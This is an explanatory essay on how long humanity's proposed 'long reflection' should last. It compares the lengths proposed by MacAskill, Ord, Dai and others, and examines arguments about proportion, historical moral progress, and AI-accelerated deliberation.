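# How Long a Long Reflection Should Last

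## What the long reflection is and when its clock starts and stops

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity postpones irreversible, civilization-wide choices while it works out what is valuable. Its main advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good. MacAskill described the idea in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), and Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the risks that could end human civilization. MacAskill starts from the fact that people have often been confident in moral views that were wrong. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill suspects that people alive now hold some views just as bad without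 noticing.

Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards starts to realize its potential, which might mean settling other galaxies or something nobody has thought of yet.

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, but the Black Death did not because Europe recovered. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, notes that Ord also counts outcomes in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a dystopia that nobody can ever escape.

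Existential security requires risk to become low and stay low, and staying low is the harder part. Ord calculates that if the risk falls to 1% per century and stays there, humanity lasts another hundred centuries on average, which is no longer than the ten-thousand-year reflection MacAskill has floated. If the risk instead shrinks by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%. The commentary adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Either way, security depends on risk over the whole future, so no measurement could identify the day humanity achieved it.

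Two more terms, lock-in and option value, explain why anyone would want to wait. Lock-in happens when values or institutions become so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change them. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay in favor of a faster, AI-assisted long reflection, argues that if people had gone out to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery across the galaxy, where abolitionists could not easily have followed. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organization where he works, MacAskill gives the example of a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep the possibilities open.

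### What waits and what carries on

Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields while ordinary life went on. He expects progress in most areas to continue during it. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the relevant passages of Ord's book, points out that most people alive during the Renaissance had nothing to do with it. So the long reflection need not make everyone a full-time philosopher, although MacAskill's picture of 10 billion people debating for millennia suggests that it would.

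Ord gave his most exact account of what waits in July and August 2026, in an exchange with Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and the difficulty of philosophy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai 2026) had argued that people are bad at philosophy, overrate their competence at it and are easily manipulated, and that these flaws are a bigger problem than lack of time to think. Dai wants people to fix them before building extremely powerful technology. Ord largely agreed, and saw Dai's process and his own as parts of the same thing. He added that the period should also produce scientific knowledge about what is achievable and the drawbacks of each path forward.

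In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that only radical technologies and choices would be put on hold. He gives two examples: superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and the spread of humanity throughout the galaxy. Humanity would delay each one until it could be sure that the risk was low, found that the risk was unavoidable, or worked out a safer version. It would then adopt those it had judged worth having. Meanwhile, people would keep building narrower and safer tools to help them think, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. Ord complains that some critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, attack a straw man, a ban on all new technology until the entire reflection is over.

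MacAskill's early wording mostly supports Ord here. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he would postpone moving to the stars and building civilization in one particular way, but nothing he says there rules out ordinary inventions such as a better battery. Technologies between these extremes are harder to classify. A drug that doubled the human lifespan might seem like ordinary medicine to the people taking it but a radical choice to anyone thinking about how societies renew themselves. Ord's rule gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which technologies must wait.

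The length of the reflection is harder to state if each technology comes off hold once people have assessed it, because each then has its own clock. People might approve some form of brain implant after forty years and galactic settlement after four thousand. A single figure then makes most sense as the wait for the last and largest choice.

### Where the count begins and ends

*The Precipice* starts the clock at existential security. Someone who wants a pause in AI development would more naturally start it on the day governments agree to stop, which could come long before existential security. Dai complains that proposals for such a pause leave open how long it should last and what it is for; a period of reflection would be one answer. The clock could also be running already. Ord describes the reflection as continuing a messy process, through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion,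 that has improved human morality over thousands of years. He is wary of formalizing it in case a formal scheme gets stuck, but without a formal structure the reflection has no definite start date.

The end of the long reflection is no easier to define than its start. It could be the first irreversible step, such as the launch of self-replicating probes toward another galaxy. Observers could date that launch to the hour, but this definition does not distinguish success from breakdown, because the period would end whether everyone had voted for the probes or an impatient faction had sent them.

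Ord's book gives a different endpoint, a final answer to the question of which future is best. That answer may be the moral truth, if there is one, or otherwise the view people would converge on after ideal reflection. *Reading List Preview* asks how anyone could know that the process was complete, and Dai's exchange with Ord raises the opposite worry, that humanity might stop too early out of collective overconfidence.

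Ord allows that people may never converge, because reason may be unable to resolve some disputes. If so, he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views, and a note in the book discusses deals in which their adherents divide up the galaxies. This gives a third possible end, a lasting settlement, which could come long before any verdict on values. Rival groups might agree within fifty years on how to divide the galaxies, for example, without ever resolving their philosophical disputes.

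The length of a long reflection can depend heavily on which events mark its start and end, as some invented dates show. Suppose governments agree in 2040 to hold off superintelligence, the risk of catastrophe becomes permanently low in 2240, the main schools of thought reach a verdict in 2440, a treaty on space follows in 2540, and the first probes leave in 2640. The reflection lasted 200 years if it ran from security to verdict, 500 years if it ran from the pause to the treaty, and 614 years if it began in 2026 and ended with the probes. These differences hardly matter if the proposal is for a million years, but they are longer than the whole reflection if the proposal is for a few decades. In that case, even the two centuries between the pause and security would be longer than the proposed reflection.

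### Before or after superintelligence

Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to come before superintelligence, after it, or either. Ord answered that he had pictured it coming before, and that he thought MacAskill had too. Part of his reason was that humanity does not have to risk building superintelligence at all, and in a well-managed world would use narrower tools instead.

MacAskill's own words from 2018 fit this badly. In January he spoke of "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and of far greater technological power. Taken alone, that could describe people with enhanced minds, whom he also mentions elsewhere. His September interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, is stronger evidence. In it he imagined that people had solved the problem of controlling AI and that obedient systems ran the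 economy. He said it would be reckless to tell such systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps devise new moral experiences, while humans keep the final judgment or hand it over very gradually. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, then said he understood the control problem and the approach to superintelligence to come first, followed by a long period of philosophy. MacAskill agreed, saying "then comes the million years of philosophy". On this evidence Ord is probably mistaken about what MacAskill had in mind, or at least MacAskill's version never required delaying superintelligence.

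Since then MacAskill has moved to a broader notion, viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. According to a footnote, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The long reflection becomes one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. The definition doesn't mention AI, and a society that had never built superintelligence could in principle meet it. But viatopia is presented as a vision for society after superintelligence, both in the title of the essay's newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, and in the summary of a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character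 matters even more than you think* (2026). MacAskill adds that, with so much machine thinking available, reflection might not take long in calendar time, and he thinks it unwise to build a long duration into the concept.

The two versions differ in the role of superintelligence as well as in their dates. In Ord's, superintelligence is the main thing put on hold. People think at roughly human speed with modest tools, and somebody has to keep every laboratory on Earth from building superintelligence throughout the period. In the other version, the reflection begins after superintelligence is built, and superintelligence does much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* supposes that a few years of this might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. This version requires humanity to have built superintelligence safely, with whatever values its builders gave it, before the reflection on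 values begins. Dai rejects that order because he thinks humans are too flawed to build or oversee such a system. A length proposed for one version is therefore of little use in estimating the other, and anyone who quotes a figure of centuries or of years should say which version it applies to.

### Whether security can come first

Both versions have humanity make itself safe first and settle its values later. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), doubts that this sequence is possible. He observes that the technology behind nuclear war is well understood and the danger comes from politics, so removing it would take a radically different political system, perhaps a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such a system is the sort of question the long reflection is meant to consider. Enhancing human intelligence raises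 the same problem. MacAskill imagines that the participants may have augmented minds, but whether humans should alter themselves in this way must be among the first questions on the agenda. Stocker concludes that humanity cannot begin the long reflection without first making a significant number of the decisions it was supposed to examine, and that some of those decisions could put the best futures out of reach.

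Part of this objection depends on MacAskill's formulation, in which extinction risk falls to "basically zero" before reflection starts. Ord sets a lower standard because he thinks zero is an impossible target and that trying to reach it may do harm. A world with a few well-guarded arsenals and a steadily falling risk of war might therefore meet his standard but not MacAskill's. The lower standard does not fully answer the objection, because Ord still expects security to require major changes to norms and institutions.

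It then matters which of those changes people could later undo. Stocker grants that environmental damage may be fixable but thinks human enhancement and certain political reforms are irreversible. For political reforms, that seems too strong as a general rule, since states have left unions and dissolved empires, and a world federation could have an exit clause. The claim is more convincing for enhancement, because if everyone who takes part in the reflection has an altered mind, they will use that mind to judge the alteration.

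The entry *Long reflection* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki reports a more general form of the criticism, which is that measures that reduce existential risk tend to use up option value, so it may make no sense to divide the future into one stage for reducing risk and another for preserving option value. Dai goes further and reverses the order. He argues that security can arrive only once the self-correction is largely finished, because people as flawed as those alive today could permanently steer the process onto a wrong path even if every outside danger were gone.

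Ord's reply to Dai also answers Stocker. He still thinks he has the order roughly right, and that humanity should put out the current fires and build good fire defenses before settling down to think. But he accepts that it is a simplification to say humanity would first eliminate every trap and then reflect. Some traps will turn up during the reflection, and he expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

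This gives up the clean boundary between the stages but keeps the priorities, which seems a fair trade for nuclear war and pandemics, since a civilization has to survive in order to reflect. The claim about slow traps is shakier. Ord's optimism rests on some three thousand years of moral progress without any formal plan, but during that time nobody was able to lock in the whole world's values at once. A world government with modern surveillance might be able to, and so might the owner of a superintelligence. Decisions about whether to create either would come early, during the rush to achieve security, and they need at least as much scrutiny as decisions about settling galaxies. Some of the reflection therefore has to happen before the long reflection officially begins, and measuring its length from the point when security is achieved leaves that part out.

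## The lengths that have been proposed and the reasons given

Most of the published figures for the length of a long reflection were given in a single sentence. MacAskill gave two in his January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, first "tens of thousands of years" and, a moment later, 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In their summary on the episode's page, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris suggest "hundreds or thousands of years" instead. MacAskill had raised the figure to perhaps a million years by the time he spoke to the Future of Life Institute that September.

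The wiki entry *Long reflection* lists several more proposals. In 2019 Hilary Greaves and colleagues wrote "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute for the theoretical questions that effective altruism raises. The same year, Dai wrote of "thousands or millions of years" in the essay *The argument from philosophical difficulty*. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" in *The Precipice*, and said in the 2026 discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the period should ideally last thousands of years. *For A Deep Reflection* proposes the shortest period, a few years, on the expectation that AI will speed up the work.

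| Who and when | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 (80,000 Hours) | 10,000 years; tens of thousands of years | Tiny next to a future of billions of years |
| Wiblin and Harris, January 2018 (episode summary) | Hundreds or thousands of years | Humanity might otherwise spread its moral errors through space |
| MacAskill, September 2018 (Future of Life Institute) | Perhaps a million years | Very little time next to the life of the Earth and stars |
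| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | None of their own; they cite MacAskill |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | The difficulty of philosophy |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries (or more) | A comparison with the Renaissance |
| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years | Moral progress so far has taken about three thousand years |
| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | A few years | AI could do the thinking much faster |

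The table makes the debate look wider than it is, because some of the proposals come from people who worked together. MacAskill and Ord founded Giving What We Can together, and in January 2018 they were writing a book on moral uncertainty with Krister Bykvist. MacAskill was also helping to set up the Global Priorities Institute. The institute's agenda mentions tens of thousands of years in a question about whether humanity should hold a long reflection at all. It cites MacAskill's 2018 remarks, so the figure is probably his. None of the eight proposals is for a period of decades, which leaves a wide gap between the AI-assisted version and all the others.

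### The argument from proportion

MacAskill defends 10,000 years by comparing it with the length of the future. Step by step, the argument in the 80,000 Hours interview runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity, or whatever it turns into, may be around for billions of years.
2. Before committing to a career, a person should spend some sensible share of their time thinking about what they value.
3. Civilization faces the same kind of choice when it decides what to do with its future.
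4. It should therefore spend a sensible share of its own time thinking, and 10,000 years out of billions is almost nothing.

MacAskill was defending a period of ten thousand years, which is 0.001% of a billion. When he asked how long a person ought to reflect before choosing a career, Wiblin answered "at least a few minutes", and then "at least .1% of the whole time". For a billion years, 0.1% is a million years, a hundred times the period MacAskill was defending. MacAskill also gave the figure of a million years that September, which may be a coincidence.

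Wiblin was presumably joking, but his two answers can be applied to an actual career. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours, which is where the organization gets its name. Spending 0.1% of that time on choosing a career would take 80 hours, or two working weeks, and spending 0.001% would take 48 minutes. Five minutes is an even smaller share, equivalent to about a thousand years out of a billion.

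MacAskill accepted the figure of a few minutes and said that the equivalent for civilization was tens of thousands of years. The arithmetic holds if the future lasts about 20 billion years, but not if it lasts one billion. The larger problem is that "a few minutes" and "0.1%" differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, and the analogy gives no reason to prefer either. Many people would think a year well spent if it saved them from the wrong profession. One year of a 40-year career is 2.5%, and 2.5% of a billion years is 25 million years.

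The answer depends just as heavily on how long humanity will last. The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill's 2022 book about the long-term future, give several possible spans. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so if it lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, it has 700,000 left. MacAskill cautiously estimates that people could live on Earth for 500 million years, although one climate study he cites allows for 1.3 billion. The Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core in about 5 billion years, and stars will continue to form for about a hundred trillion years.

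| Years humanity has left | 0.001% of them | 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 7 years | 700 years |
| 500 million | 5,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 1 billion | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| 5 billion | 50,000 years | 5 million years |
| 100 trillion | 1 billion years | 100 billion years |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because a civilization that had achieved existential security could reasonably expect to outlast the average mammal species. The bottom row is absurd, because humanity would spend a billion years on Earth deciding whether to leave it, twice MacAskill's cautious estimate of how long the planet will stay habitable for people. That row is also circular, because only a civilization that settles other star systems could last the hundred trillion years, and whether to settle them is one of the questions humanity has to answer during the reflection.

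In September 2018, Lucas Perry asked MacAskill whether the value lost through delay should limit the length of the reflection. MacAskill replied that there are half a billion to a billion years left on Earth and a hundred trillion before the stars burn out, and concluded that even a million years was very little time. A million years is short compared with those spans, but by the same reasoning, a delay of ten million or a hundred million years would also be acceptable.

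### Why a cheap wait may still be a bad one

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that humanity could wait a long time without losing much of its future, and waiting might still do no good. Imagine two civilizations that each have a billion years ahead of them. One needs 300 years of work to answer the main moral questions, and the other needs 50,000. By the argument from proportion, both should wait 10,000 years. The first would spend 9,700 of those years waiting after it had its answers, and the second would stop with four fifths of the work left.

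Humanity should continue the long reflection only as long as another year improves the final choice by more than the delay loses. The share of the future that has already passed matters only as a rough guide to that loss, because delay may lose humanity galaxies as well as years.

MacAskill sees that his argument needs a premise about progress. When Wiblin teased him about turning entire planets over to academic philosophy, he replied that moral philosophy is important if one takes moral uncertainty seriously and thinks people "can at least make some progress" on it. This premise is modest and probably true, but it is too weak to support any particular length, since people could make some progress for a century and then get stuck. Ten thousand years of reflection is worthwhile only if progress continues for about that long.

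*For A Deep Reflection* gives a different argument that more thinking would help. It argues that it would be a strange coincidence if people already did exactly the right amount of thinking before big decisions, so anyone who doubts that more would help should probably want less. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is content with how humanity makes decisions now, but it only bears on whether to think more or less, not on how long to reflect. Someone could make the same argument in the five-thousandth year of a reflection, and people would still have to judge whether another year was likely to help or hurt.

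A longer reflection could do harm. A reader who commented on the essay argues that any step in a chain of reasoning may be mistaken, so the longer people reason without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to end up badly wrong. If that is right, an extra thousand years of pure argument might leave humanity with worse values than it had before. The same reader would rather humanity reflect while expanding into space than delay the expansion by much.

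The career analogy has a problem here too. One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a high-school student who decides that she values being a doctor because her parents would be proud of her. She trains for more than ten years and discovers in her first month of practice that she hates it. A few weeks on a hospital ward at sixteen might have done more to prevent this than another year of reflection. If moral learning works like this, people would learn more by trying out unfamiliar ways of living on a small scale than by extending the debate, and the number of years would be a poor measure of how much they had reflected. Humanity can follow this advice only so far, because it can try out a new kind of community in one town but cannot easily try out the permanent settlement of a galaxy.

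People who hear of a ten-thousand-year reflection for the first time tend to think it ridiculously long, and the argument from proportion is still a good reply to them. In the September interview, MacAskill said that humanity should get into a position where it can take as long as it needs, which suggests that he never thought of 10,000 or a million years as the result of a calculation. It would be a mistake to quote either number as an estimate of how long the work will take.

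### The argument from history

Ord bases his answer on how long moral progress has taken so far. In his exchange with Dai in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he points to the progress of the last three thousand years, much of it made when few people had the ability and freedom to think about such things and those few were often cut off from each other. He thinks the process should succeed if humanity removes the traps where it could get stuck and then allows enough time. Since progress has been slow, he expects the rest to take a long time too, and would ideally allow thousands of years. He uses the size of the future only to set an upper limit, which he puts at millions of years.

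This is a better kind of reason, because it concerns what the years would achieve. If historians showed that moral views had improved much faster or slower than Ord believes, he would have reason to change his figure, but the finding would not affect the argument from proportion.

But the pace of past progress tells us how long a reflection would take only if we also know how much progress remains. If three thousand years have taken humanity halfway to a good understanding of value, then at the same pace it needs another three thousand, but if they have taken it a tenth of the way, it needs 27,000. Ord does not say how far along he thinks humanity is, and it is hard to see how anyone could know. Dai, who also rests his hopes on this record, calls the progress mysterious, and it is risky to extend a trend for thousands of years without knowing what caused it.

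Ord offers the small number of people who could do the thinking as grounds for optimism, but it also makes his figure less secure. Billions of educated people in regular contact could perhaps repeat the work of those three thousand years in much less time. What We Owe The Future estimates that human beings have lived 3.7 trillion years of life between them so far. MacAskill's 10 billion people would live a hundred trillion in 10,000 years, about 27 times as much. His proposal is enormous by historical standards if progress depends on the amount of thinking, but the extra people may help very little if it depends on generations growing up and replacing their elders.

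### Why the figures are so far apart

A million years is several thousand times as long as a few centuries, and several hundred thousand times as long as a few years. Different assumptions about the speed of thought explain part of the gap between these proposals. *For A Deep Reflection* supposes that AI can fit more than a thousand years of human reflection into a few years. If "a few" means three, AI would reflect more than 300 times as fast as humans. At that speed, MacAskill's 10,000 years would shrink to about 30, which is one way to arrive at a reflection lasting decades.

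Another way to measure the length of the reflection is to count the time spent waiting for better AI. The essay compares the AI systems of 2023 with Fable, Anthropic's model of 2026, and then considers a further decade or more of similar progress. It recommends making no decision of cosmic importance until this better decision-maker exists. Counted from 2026, the wait would be perhaps fifteen years.

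Speed does not explain the difference between MacAskill and Ord, however. MacAskill's version had the more powerful thinkers, which by itself would predict a shorter reflection, but he gave the longer figures. One possible explanation is that he left the final judgment to human beings, who would still need time to read the machines' arguments, however quickly the machines might produce them.

The proposed lengths are also for reflections with different goals. In January 2018 MacAskill wanted humanity to find out what is of value and what the meaning of life is, which could take forever. But in the same 80,000 Hours interview he accepted that some disagreements might never go away, and that part of civilization might then pursue art and human flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. In September he described a simpler arrangement, in which ten billion people could each receive an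 equal share of the universe and then trade with one another. He thought this would turn out pretty well, though perhaps not as well as possible. Agreeing on that should take far less time than finding the meaning of life. Dai sets a far more demanding standard. He wants people to keep correcting themselves until they can rightly justify reshaping the universe as they wish. He also says that the process may fail, in which case no length would be enough.

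Some of these numbers were not meant as estimates. MacAskill's wording in September was "Perhaps it's a period of a million years or something", and he was just as imprecise about the other large numbers in that conversation. After admitting that he always forgets these figures, he supposed that there were about ten trillion galaxies and suggested that each of the ten billion people might receive a thousand. What We Owe The Future cites estimates of between 4.3 billion and about 20 billion for the galaxies that humanity could reach, which is two per person at most. His point about sharing did not depend on the number of galaxies being right to within a factor of 500, and his point about patience would likewise stand if the number of years were wrong by a similar factor.

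Ord's 2026 figure deserves more weight than the others that assume human thinkers, because he chose it in reply to a serious critic and gave a reason that bears on how long the work would take. But he gave it in a parenthesis in an online comment, and the upper bound is the only number he says he has calculated.

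## Calendar time, deliberative time and the number of thinkers

A "year of reflection" can mean three different things. Calendar time is time as clocks in the outside world measure it. Deliberative time is time as the thinkers experience it, which differs from calendar time if their minds run faster or slower than a human brain. Person-years of thought are the number of thinkers multiplied by the deliberative years that each of them spends. If N thinkers reflect for C calendar years, with minds that run s times as fast as a human brain, then:

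- deliberative years = s × C
- person-years of thought = N × s × C

In MacAskill's example of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, everyone thinks at human speed, so calendar time and deliberative time are the same. The debate takes 10^10 × 10^4 = 10^14 person-years, or a hundred trillion. If the same 10 billion minds ran 1,000 times faster, they would complete 10,000 deliberative years in 10 calendar years. Other combinations match MacAskill's example on one measure but differ greatly from it on another.

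| Thinkers | Calendar years | Deliberative years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at human speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10^14 |
| 10 billion minds, 1,000 times faster | 10 | 10,000 | 10^14 |
| 10 trillion minds at human speed | 10 | 10 | 10^14 |
| 100 minds, 1,000 times faster | 10 | 10,000 | 10^6 |

The 10 trillion minds do as much thinking as MacAskill's 10 billion people, but each has at most ten years to change its views. The 100 fast minds debate for as long as MacAskill's people but do only a hundred-millionth as much thinking.

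Even a figure in deliberative years doesn't specify whether the same thinkers take part throughout. With ordinary lifespans, nobody would live through all 10,000 years of MacAskill's debate. Stocker counts 500 generations, so the deliberation would be carried out by a community whose members keep dying and handing over to their children. A digital mind could work through the whole period, but it would probably forget things, get bored and grow attached to its own theories in ways that 500 successive generations would not.

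MacAskill's figure of 10^14 person-years counts all the years people live. If everyone gave the debate one hour of a 40-hour working week, they would spend 2.5 trillion working years on it.

### The case for a short calendar period

Stocker doubts that people would keep up a long reflection, and thinks the best reply is that it might take only a few days. His figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which argues that an advanced civilization could simulate all of its ancestors. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that all human thought to date has taken between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second.

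The top figure assumes about 100 billion people so far and 10^17 operations per second for each brain, according to PBS's *Are we living in someone else’s fantasy?*. That figure looks slightly too low, because at the same rate the 3.7 trillion years of life estimated in *What We Owe The Future* come to about 10^37 operations, ten times as many. Bostrom says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not affect his argument, and this tenfold difference hardly affects Stocker's.

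MacAskill's proposal amounts to a hundred trillion person-years, which is about 3 × 10^21 seconds of thought, or 3 × 10^38 operations at the top rate. The planet-sized computer would finish in a third of a millisecond, and in one day it could run the 10,000-year reflection about 270 million times.

But this calculation counts only the amount of thinking. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a planet the size of Earth, so the reflection would be over before any of the 10 billion participants could get a message to the other side of the machine, let alone debate with anyone there. A million successive rounds of argument and reply across the machine would take about a day, so Stocker's guess of a few days is more sensible than an estimate based only on the operation count.

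Stocker himself raises two objections. The first is that somebody must build the computer, and humanity could go badly wrong during the construction, so those years should count toward the total. The second is that a reflection lasting days would no longer be the long middle stage in Ord's account of history. This complicates Ord's account but doesn't justify a longer reflection.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from current trends instead of physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold each year, with a factor of 2.5 from computing hardware and a factor of 10 from lower running costs. The human research workforce, roughly ten million people, grows by about 4% a year. Total research should therefore rise very fast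 once AI systems can do as much of it as all those people, and they think a century of technological progress would probably follow within a decade.

Their growth rates can also be used to estimate how quickly AI could match MacAskill's 10^14 person-years. Suppose AI systems start with the research capacity of ten million people and this capacity grows 25-fold each year. They would match 10 billion researchers after a little over two years and complete 10^14 person-years of work in about five and a half. If only 1% of the effort went to moral questions, completing that much work on them would take about seven years. If capacity grew five-fold each year, the paper's more conservative assumption, the full effort would take just over ten years. These estimates assume that trends continue for years after AI reaches human level, but even with large errors, the time needed would still be measured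 in decades.

*For A Deep Reflection* relies on this paper when it suggests fitting a thousand years of reflection into a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious about reflection. It suggests an international agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that society can use superintelligence to think about how to govern settlement, but it doesn't say how long the delay should last.

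### What does not compress

Engineers meet a similar problem when they spread a computer program over many processors. The part of the program that will not run any faster sets a minimum for the total time, a result known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a reflection would take T years at human speed. If a share f of it cannot go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, then:

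new length = T × (f + (1 − f)/s)

For a 10,000-year process with f = 5% and s = 1,000, the slow part takes 500 years and the rest takes 9.5 years. If the machines became another thousand times faster, the 9.5 years would shrink to about three and a half days, but the slow part would still take 500 years.

| Share that cannot go faster | Length with minds 1,000 times faster | Length with infinitely fast minds |
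|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 13 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 110 years | 100 years |
| 5% | 510 years | 500 years |
| 20% | 2,008 years | 2,000 years |

The 10,000 years would fit into three only if no more than 0.03% of the process needed ordinary time, even with the machines doing the rest instantly.

The 5% is only an illustration, and percentages may be misleading, since a child takes about as long to grow up in a 1,000-year reflection as in a 10,000-year one. Slow steps can also overlap. Fifty towns could try out fifty constitutions at once while machines worked on the ethics of population size. The reflection therefore has to last at least as long as the longest chain of slow steps that must happen one after another.

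Some chains consist entirely of thought. A philosopher cannot answer an objection before anyone has raised it, and may need the answer before she can see the next objection. Extra thinkers do little to shorten such a chain, but faster ones shorten it a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that developers with twice the computing power can either run more AI researchers or give each one twice as much time to reason step by step. For a long philosophical argument, the extra reasoning time may be much more valuable than the extra researchers.

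Neither use would speed up experiments in living, John Stuart Mill's term for trying out different ways of life to see how they turn out. Learning how a new way of raising children affects those children as adults would take about 25 years, and learning how they treat their own children would take 50. If the results led people to revise the method and test it for another 50 years, the whole process would take a century. The machines could speed it up only by designing a better trial.

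They might try simulating the trial instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good simulations to replace physical experiments in some fields, perhaps even in the social sciences. But Bostrom assumes that a computer that copied the workings of a brain in enough detail would be conscious. If he is right, a simulation detailed enough to show what life in a new society was like might contain conscious people, some of them miserable. Stocker similarly worries that humanity might create and destroy trillions of AI minds to reach the long reflection and only then ask whether they mattered. A cruder simulation would avoid this problem but would be weaker evidence about how people would find the life.

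The last slow step is for ordinary people to understand and accept the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a thousandfold acceleration, the equivalent would be one minute a day. Elections, treaty negotiations and the training of officials would lag in the same way.

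The amount of reading would be a problem too. If the machines condensed every million person-years of thought into one page, MacAskill's 10^14 person-years would still fill 100 million pages. Someone who read a page every two minutes, for 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly 1,700 years to finish. People could divide up the reading, or read only the conclusions, but they would then have to trust other readers or the machines for the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people may become more stubborn once they know that AI can argue well for any view, and leaders may reject advice they dislike even when it is right.

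Humanity could skip this step and save a great deal of time by letting the machines decide, but whether to hand over the decision is one of the choices a long reflection is supposed to examine first.

### Whether more thinkers can replace more time

Extra thinkers bring diminishing returns even in technology. In the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, total research effort must grow 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. Ten-million-fold growth yields only a little over three hundred years of progress. Returns diminish because researchers duplicate one another's work and discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones have been made. If moral philosophy behaves similarly, this conservative case falls well short of a thousand years of progress in a few years.

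AI thinkers may be worth even less than these figures suggest if many of them are copies. Suppose n thinkers estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two thinkers' errors have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent thinkers, a number that approaches 1/r as n grows. If r is 0.05, a billion thinkers are worth no more than 20 independent ones, and if r is 0.5, as it might be for copies of one system, they are worth no more than two. Philosophy also involves finding new arguments, and one thinker who finds one can outweigh a million others, but copies are likely to miss the same arguments.

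One participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks that moral progress comes partly from ideas spreading among people with different blind spots, who correct each other. He worries that if society hands much of its thinking to AI, a few prolific systems with a narrow range of ideas will dominate the exchange. Developers could reduce this danger by training systems on different material and giving them different habits of argument. Humans share blind spots too, which is largely why they would need a long reflection. But over a thousand calendar years, people would encounter new circumstances, which might expose errors that a billion copies of this year's best system would all make.

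Stocker suspects that philosophers need the pressures of particular circumstances. He grants that pure mathematics may be a matter of computation, so that more and smarter minds would produce more of it, but he doubts that philosophy works this way. He thinks Thucydides, who wanted to write something that would last forever, could have written it only in his own time and place. A machine that worked through 10,000 deliberative years in a closed room might miss what such pressures contribute.

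The larger difficulty is knowing whether the machines' philosophy is any good. Another participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines someone trying to find the prime factors of a number with more than 600 digits. She finds 2 and 7 at once, searches for a hundred years without finding another, and decides that the rest must be prime. Then someone suggests an enormous third factor, and a single division confirms it. Next a hypnotist convinces her that the answer is 2 × 2. Multiplying would quickly expose that mistake too, but ethics has no such check for people who have been talked into a bad theory. In reply, someone points out that a number has the same factors whatever method people use to find them, while on some views of ethics the right values are whatever a good process of reflection would produce. If so, people would have to check the process, and it isn't clear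 what they would check it against.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that moral reasoning gets no feedback from experience, which makes deep mistakes easy. As a rough substitute, he suggested checking how the bold claims of past moral theories have fared. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill called for women's education and votes for women when few people agreed, while Kant thought that women had no place in civil society. The comparison favors Bentham and Mill's theory if later opinion is right. The test is also slow, because people must wait for later generations to judge the claims.

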